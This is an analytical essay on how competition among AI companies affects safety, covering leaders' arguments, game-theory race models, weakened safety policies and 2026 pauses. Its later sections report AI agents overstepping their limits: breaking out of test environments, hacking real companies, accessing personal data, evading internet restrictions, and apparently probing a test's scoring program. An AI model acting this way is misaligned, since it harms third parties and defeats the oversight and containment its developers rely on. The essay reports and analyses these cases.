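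Bauschard's last question is hard to answer. The argument works only if AI can be powerful enough to decide a conflict and still controllable enough to decide it for its owner. Such AI may well be possible, for example a system that finds weaknesses in enemy networks but has no aims of its own. But the people making this argument also warn about losing control of AI, so they need to explain why their side would keep control of systems as capable as the ones they worry about. They also have to trust their own governments. Amodei doesn't fully trust his, since he wants new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect citizens of democracies from AI surveillance.

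Even if the argument succeeded, it would support an American lead over China, not Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and it wouldn't require going as fast as possible. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead, and has enough other ways to restrain China, to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei is asking the country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The country could do both if chip controls slow China more than caution slows the United States. The case for urgency also depends on China's government racing to superintelligence, and the evidence for that is weak.

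### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. If AI will soon cure most major diseases, as he believes, then people it could have saved will die during each year of delay.

This is a serious harm, but a modest reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. The threshold would be higher if AI could prevent more deaths and lower if future generations count too. But someone who considers extinction from AI as serious a risk as nuclear war can use this argument against delay only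 if the extra time would do almost nothing for safety.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the first calls for one came, because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave. Slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them, and he now wants the extra time to study them.

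He has a good point about laboratory research. But the 2023 letter also called for time to establish shared safety rules and independent auditors, and developers didn't need better models to begin on those. In November 2026, Amodei was still asking lawmakers for independent testing and auditing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

### Money, staff and ambition

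The companies would have reasons to go on even if all these arguments failed. One is that their customers can leave almost at once. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the technology writer Cory Doctorow (2026) reports asking makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. All of them said they could switch to another supplier with a click. A company that holds back its best model risks losing customers just as easily.

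Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but hasn't said how large.

Data centres add to the pressure because companies must pay for them whether or not they have a new model to sell. Once SpaceX delivers all the computers Anthropic has agreed to rent, six weeks' rent will be about $4.3 billion. During a delay, Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers or run safety research, but it would owe the rent on schedule while income from the next model came later. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, notes that AI companies are taking on enormous debts while committing hundreds of billions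 of dollars to data centres. Those commitments make sense only if models keep getting much better, so a company that has made them can't easily change its mind.

A stock listing brings in shareholders who may object to delays, and it lets staff see every day how much money a delay might cost them. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages nearly $44 million each, though the shares are surely spread unevenly. Employees other than the founders could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

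Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to counter this pressure. It appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, so its ability to protect safety depends on at least one founder continuing to support it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for a few months, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". That hasn't happened, and the founders may be more cautious than the shareholders.

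Investors have so far tolerated a short delay. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Tech Trenches noted that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares, so it's unclear how much the announcement contributed. A six-week delay is also only a mild test of investors' patience. Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

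Executives also have to think about their researchers, who may prefer to work where the models are best and the computers most plentiful, though there's less evidence for this than people tend to assume. Several prominent researchers left Google DeepMind in the months when its models were late, but it isn't clear which problem caused the other. At Anthropic, the complaint has been that the company is moving too fast. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with it in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A company that slowed down would probably lose some researchers and keep others, and it might worry most about losing the ones who know how to train its models.

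Personal ambition is the hardest motive to measure. OpenAI's founders suspected one another of it in 2017, while arguing over who would control the company. Altman was fairly open about his own enthusiasm on November 30, when he called for limits on superintelligence and said this was not a position he was naturally excited about. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

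This matters even if the leaders are sincere. Most people who decided the risk was too great either never founded an AI company or left, as Coxon did. Those who remain found the arguments for continuing persuasive, and a great deal of their money now depends on those arguments.

### Are the warnings self-serving?

Doctorow thinks the leaders fear their competitors, not their products. He argues that AI companies lose money on each new customer and can't raise prices, because customers would switch. So they have to keep building better models to hold their position in the market. They could end this race by agreeing not to compete, but that would break antitrust law, and Chinese open-weight models would take their customers anyway. But if governments came to fear superintelligence, they might permit the agreement and keep the Chinese models out. Doctorow calls alarm about superintelligence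 "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the industry's boasts but presents them as warnings.

Others have made similar charges for years. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy. Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would hurt open models, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. Amodei rejects these accusations.

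Several facts fit Doctorow's account. Amodei wants the leading American companies to coordinate on limits to their progress, and says they would need government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He also wants tighter controls on chips for China. Government tests and waiting periods would be easier to bear for a company that has just raised $81 billion than for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. And Meta was missing from the extinction statement, as the statement's supporters pointed out in *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*. Meta was then giving its models away, so its absence is what you would expect if companies' fears followed their business interests.

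The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence. Tech Trenches notes that all of this year's warnings came near a product launch or a financing event, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic released so many models in the autumn that almost any date would have been close to a release. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei timed his September essay to help the stock offering.

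Doctorow's account explains the early history less well. Altman, Musk and Sutskever wrote to one another about the dangers of AI between 2015 and 2018, when they had no product to promote and no reason to think the public would read their emails. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the extinction statement, and they weren't running companies that stood to gain from it.

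The Center for AI Safety, which organised that statement, also criticises the companies. In November 2026 it published another, "MisAnthropic", saying that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and had used its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed both. "MisAnthropic" supports part of the charge against the companies, that they profit from seeming careful, but the Center plainly believes the danger is real.

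Doctorow's economic argument also looks doubtful when applied to Anthropic, which reported an adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026. He could fairly object that adjusted figures leave out some real costs. But Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a single quarter, and a company growing that fast doesn't look desperate to escape its competitors.

So the fear seems to be mostly sincere, though it is also useful to the companies. The policies a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than how worried it sounds. In his November essay, Amodei said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company looking only for protection would want the opposite on both points.

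But in October Politico had reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text leaked, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state rules.

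## What do formal models say a race does to safety?

Developers in a race may cut corners even though none of them wants to, and game theory can help work out when. A modeller gives each developer a few choices, puts a number on every outcome, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing only its own. These models are useful for finding out which facts determine whether developers cut corners, but they don't measure the real risk of catastrophe, because the numbers are usually invented.

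### Two developers, two choices

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models two equally capable developers who can each hold back or race to build superintelligence. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, and a catastrophe is worth −90 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

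The best choice depends on how likely it is that whoever builds the system will lose control of it. At 5%, a developer that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What happens | Your payoff at 5% risk | Your payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| You hold back, your rival races | −14 | −26 |
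| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). Both therefore race and get −4.5 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

At 20%, the game is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A developer that races while its rival holds back now gets −10, which is worse than if it had also held back, so two developers that trust each other will both hold back. But a developer that expects its rival to race is still better off racing, because it gets −18 instead of −26.

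With these payoffs, the game changes from one kind to the other at a risk of 10%. This threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the cost of catastrophe, here 10 / (10 + 90). If a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%. The essay concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in principle, since Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

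Some leaders talk as though they were in a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) to introduce their model.

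Preferring joint restraint isn't enough to produce it, though. At 20% risk, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. At 12% risk, that threshold is 81%. The essay is right that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise the trust required. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, the threshold at 20% risk would rise from 44% to 71%.

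*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, and it shows how much trust restraint can require. In its example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. So the United States builds, and it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

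The two developers may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first races whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, races too. They can restrain each other only if both think the risk is high.

### Racing to the precipice

Real developers differ in skill and can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model that allows for both.

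Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

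Take two teams that know each other's skill, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so it expects about s − Δ.

The follower accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

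With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is therefore only 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster four times out of five. At e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from accepting defeat and almost 0.4 from winning, so the follower would cut its own safety and win. At e = 0.2 or below, the leader can take every precaution. The follower never wins in these cases, but when e is above 0.2, the threat that it might win makes the leader take fewer precautions.

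The model measures a lead in units of safety rather than months, so a lead of 0.2 means that the follower could draw level by giving up a fifth of full safety. If dropping every precaution would save a developer a year, a lead of 0.2 is about two and a half months, which seems to be roughly the gap between the top American companies. If it would save only three months, the same two and a half months would be a lead of 0.8. The model's result therefore depends heavily on how much time safety work takes, which public estimates of the companies' leads don't include.

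Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. At µ = 2, for instance, the best possible team is ahead of the worst by twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
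|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

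Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a different model. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much like the two developers who end up with −4.5.

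### Does it help to know what a rival is doing?

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that knowing the teams' skill levels can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 are both planning to be completely safe. If one knows that its rival is exactly 0.1 ahead, it can guarantee a win instead of a loss by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of its safety. If it knows neither team's skill, the same sacrifice raises its chance of winning by only about five percentage points, too little to make up for the added risk of disaster.

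The paper's abstract presents this as a general rule, but the last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race is safer if all teams know each other's skill than if each team knows only its own. It is still safest if no team knows even its own skill, but developers can hardly return to that when they publish test scores every few weeks.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that disclosure leads rivals to cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close together, but to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, because the one behind may give up. A country that overestimates its rival may also take unnecessary risks. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In *Racing to the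 Precipice*, any lead in score makes victory certain, which helps explain its gloomier result.

*Racing to Ruin* concerns whether a rival has stopped, whereas the previous two models concern how capable a rival is. Fudenberg and Koh imagine two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Either can stop for good and keep earning money from what it has already built. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but only up to a definite limit. If they find out slowly enough, neither can count on the other to respond in time, and in some equilibria both race until disaster is certain.

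Faster detection isn't always better even here. Each firm would like its rival to stop first, and a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news instead of stopping at once. Two rational firms that would prefer to stop will also keep going until the disaster happens if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops.

### Leaders and laggards

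The closest races are the most dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, but not always in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where countries can wait and learn how to use a technology more safely. A country that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile country that is only somewhat behind uses it anyway, because doing so gives it a real chance of winning. If that country catches up, it can be more careful, and the shared risk falls.

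*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a different mix of outcomes by giving countries only two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries fear losing control enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less, they may be in a stag hunt, where each is better off pausing only if the other does too. Or both may race, which is most likely when they are almost level. In some cases the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

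The study also finds that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed. By that reasoning, executives who announce that superintelligence is about to arrive make restraint harder. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% figure comes from surveys in which experts disagreed widely.

People in a laboratory experiment behaved more like the hostile laggard than the cautious one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. A planned comparison of different risk levels didn't support the researchers' prediction.

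Players in this experiment had a strong incentive to choose unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, two safe players earned 1 each per round and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The only drawback of unsafe development came later, through a risk that grew with every unsafe choice. A race lasted nine rounds on average, so players who ignored that risk could do very well for a while. The experiment is better evidence of people's dislike of being behind than of how carefully a company would weigh a catastrophe.

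### If there is more than one winner

Most of these models have a single prize. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* mostly disappears. A developer that would be 90% as well off after a rival's success has an e of 0.1, and the leader then needs a lead of only 0.1 to take every precaution. In that case, the same formula no longer predicts that close competitors will abandon safety. Companies that compete only for customers may be in roughly this position, but governments that expect the winner to dominate the world are not.

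Several winners also mean several systems that could go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, so in their model a careful leader with a long lead protects everyone. That conclusion fails if later systems can also cause a catastrophe. If five developers each release a system with an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%.

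Holding back becomes more attractive in the two-by-two game if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes in an author comment that, at high enough risk, each developer would then hold back even against a rival that raced, because joining in would add a second danger to the one it already faced.

### If there is no finish line

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, and then one team wins. Real companies release a model every few months and can slow down or speed up in response to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of ongoing race. In it, safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety research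 does.

For example, suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and being ahead of it carries a constant annual risk of disaster. Each firm also discounts future profits by more than 10% a year. The outcome then depends on the risk:

- Below about 5% a year, two firms that start level with safety can't sustain pacing. Racing together instead of pacing together adds five percentage points to the growth of each firm's profits, which is more than the risk takes away.
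- Between about 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above about 10%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm gains ten points of growth by racing while its rival's plans stay the same, and the risk now outweighs even that.

The firms can therefore restrain themselves without a treaty, which never happens in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. But they count only their own lost profits, and both would accept a 4% annual risk of a disaster that might kill many other people. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they cared about those people too.

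Pacing also requires the leader to slow down or stop while its rival races to catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead. Washington seems unlikely to accept this arrangement with Beijing, though two American companies might accept it with each other.

Secret progress makes pacing harder. A firm that can keep new models secret for months can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't undo by speeding up later. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing may therefore last only if others see new models after a short delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, who works inside a company and can see its unreleased models, could shorten that delay.

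*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to go too fast into impatience, the danger a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Without the contest, a developer could still go too fast because it wanted its profits soon.

### If safety does more than slow a developer down

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all safety work slows a team down, but some precautions also improve the product, such as those that stop an agent from deleting a business's files. If the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow a team down, a follower would gain nothing by going below 0.3. At maximum enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 could then choose a safety level of 0.5 without being overtaken, compared with 0.2 in the original model. Two equally skilled teams would choose 0.3, compared with zero in the original model.

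This weakens the prediction that close rivals give up every precaution. It probably helps more with everyday reliability than with rare catastrophes, because customers can't reward a developer for preventing something they have never seen happen.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a country has a cautious version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster and a more powerful one with a 30% risk, and uses the cautious one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful version to 15%. If that persuades the country to switch, its risk of disaster triples. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can reduce or reverse the benefit of safety work when rivals aren't yet using the most dangerous technology. Once they are using it, making it safer reduces the risk.

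In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that wait for it give up less growth. But the effect of safety research depends on what it achieves. If it makes a tempting system somewhat less dangerous, a developer may decide to use that system. If it raises the level of capability that developers can reach without danger, they have less reason to go beyond that level. Better alignment methods could have either effect, depending on whether developers use them to justify releasing a system they would otherwise have held back.

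## What has competition done to safety in practice?

Competition has led AI companies to weaken some of their safety promises, and a few have more or less acknowledged this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still delayed models for safety reasons in 2026. It is harder to judge how much competition contributed to that year's security incidents, because a company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes.

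### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangerous abilities from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some of those who tested o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released that April, had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months, so testers with only a week might well have missed them.

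OpenAI answered that it had found more efficient ways to test, including automated ones. Automation helps with tests that consist of fixed questions, but less with tests where people have to keep inventing new ways to get something dangerous out of a model. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had relatively little time to do so.

The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals, and an earlier case suggests the same cause. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. The timing suggests that OpenAI chose the date to upstage Google, but doesn't prove it.

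Anthropic faced the same rivals in early 2025 but reacted differently. Days before it planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take the time they needed to assess the risk, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg. The model turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared. Company leaders evidently still have some choice about how long to test despite competition, at least when the delay is short.

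### Promises that depend on rivals

In the same month as the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

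A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, strict limits on a second model protect fewer people. But the argument doesn't work for loss of control, because each system that escapes its developer's control is a new danger, however many others have already escaped.

Anthropic's 2024 policy contained an exception similar to OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Competition is plainly the reason for such clauses, since they mention competitors. A clause lowers safeguards only if a company uses it, but when several companies have one, a single careless release could give all of them grounds to relax their safeguards.

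Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Under the version that took effect on February 24, Anthropic has to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. A developer two months ahead would therefore have to delay for at most about two months, and one level with its rivals would not have to delay at all. This is close to the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

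Competition was a direct cause of Anthropic's decision to rewrite its promise. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic had other reasons to rewrite it, including the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and the lack of progress on regulation, but they don't explain why the new version depends on the size of Anthropic's lead.

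Anthropic had also never been in a position where keeping the pledge would have hurt the company, so it's hard to know what the world lost. Anthropic might have broken it anyway, though breaking a public promise would at least have been embarrassing.

### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that is smarter than people.

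The three leading companies got the best grades even though they are only a few months apart, which suggests that close competition is not the main thing lowering standards. Being behind might matter more, as it did in the laboratory experiment where participants took more risks after falling behind. But the leading companies also have larger safety teams and publish more, and a panel can give little credit for work it can't see. The grades predate the incidents and pauses of 2026, and they come from an organisation that already thought the race should slow down.

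### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He gave up unvested shares two months before a stock listing that would have made them very valuable, so money is unlikely to have been his motive. He blamed both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that he objected to the race rather than to a particular decision by his employer.

Evan Hubinger, a prominent alignment researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same month. Some of the safety researchers who broke with the company that year thought it had brought recursive self-improvement closer.

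These departures are good evidence that informed people think competition is making AI more dangerous, but weaker evidence of what competition has done so far. Coxon's warning was about where the race is heading. The resignations could themselves weaken safety, since a company that loses its most worried researchers has fewer people to argue for a delay.

### Agents that attacked real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

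Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then paused some training, and in late August it published a report on the attack alongside outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September.

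Similar cases soon came out at three of OpenAI's competitors:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations.
- Meta disclosed on August 5 that a Muse model had hacked another company. It blamed a mistake in a test run by Irregular, a security start-up, which had left the model with access to the internet.
- Google disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It did so after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

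Anthropic gave more detail in its stock-market filing in October. Four of its models had reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One of them, an early version working on an impossible task, changed a stranger's system settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic blamed an error that left a testing partner's environment connected to the internet. It notified everyone affected and said it found no sign that the models were trying to escape human oversight or coordinate with one another.

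The companies attribute the failures to faulty test set-ups and don't mention deadlines. That doesn't rule out haste, because a company is unlikely to admit that it rushed. Four rivals had the same kind of failure within a few months. They may all have rushed to build capable agents before they knew how to contain them, or they may share the same weaknesses because they use similar methods and testing arrangements. A careful company with no competitors could also have left a test environment connected to the internet if it had never run such a test before.

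Competition probably made these incidents more likely by bringing such agents into existence sooner, but nobody has shown that it caused any of them. The models' behaviour matters too, since an internet connection does no harm if the agent stays within its task. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic, cites tests from late July in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

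Competition is more plausibly to blame for Google's silence. The company disclosed its incidents four months after they happened, and only after a journalist asked. No company wants to be the only one admitting that its AI hacks people. By contrast, Anthropic announced the results of its review nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Once one company had admitted to incidents, it was easier for others to do the same, and riskier for them not to look for incidents of their own.

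The problem continued after the disclosures. In late September, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce said their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Pauses and delays

Most of the companies' pauses in 2026 came after these incidents began. The table gives the date each pause took place, unless otherwise noted.

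| Date | Company | What it stopped | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 (announced in April) | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Access for selected organisations, and sales of other models |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Its models had reached real systems | Other training and sales |
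| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack | Work on GPT-6 Astra that met the new controls |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent in training had evaded limits on internet access | Work on less capable models |
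| Reported September 28, 2026 | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | The model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Sales of GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Disclosed September 2026 | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Months, according to Alexandr Wang | Safety and security | No details given |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and better alignment | Smaller research projects and sales |
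| Announced November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Its misuse filters weren't good enough | Sales of existing models |
| Announced November 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not given | More testing and stronger monitoring | Limited internal use |
| Announced November 30, 2026, as a trial | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days per model | Time for people to study the model | Safety and security research |

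None of these pauses stopped a company's work altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before it announced that it was holding back new models. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

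Amodei announced several measures at Anthropic at once, including a six-week delay to pretraining the next model and a separate hold on releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) confuses the two, describing the six weeks as a delay to the release of the latest model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes them and notes that smaller-scale research is continuing.

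OpenAI's pauses were mostly reactions to something that had gone wrong. Anthropic says its pretraining delay was not, and there is some reason to believe it was more than a slipped schedule. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A company that had only missed a deadline would be unlikely to take that many people off the late work.

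The delay does serve Anthropic's commercial interests, though. The company told investors that it wanted to prevent the theft of its models' trained parameters and its intellectual property. The thief could be a criminal, a hostile government or a competitor. Competition can therefore give a company a reason to improve its security, even while it discourages other precautions. It gives a company much less reason to improve alignment, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people.

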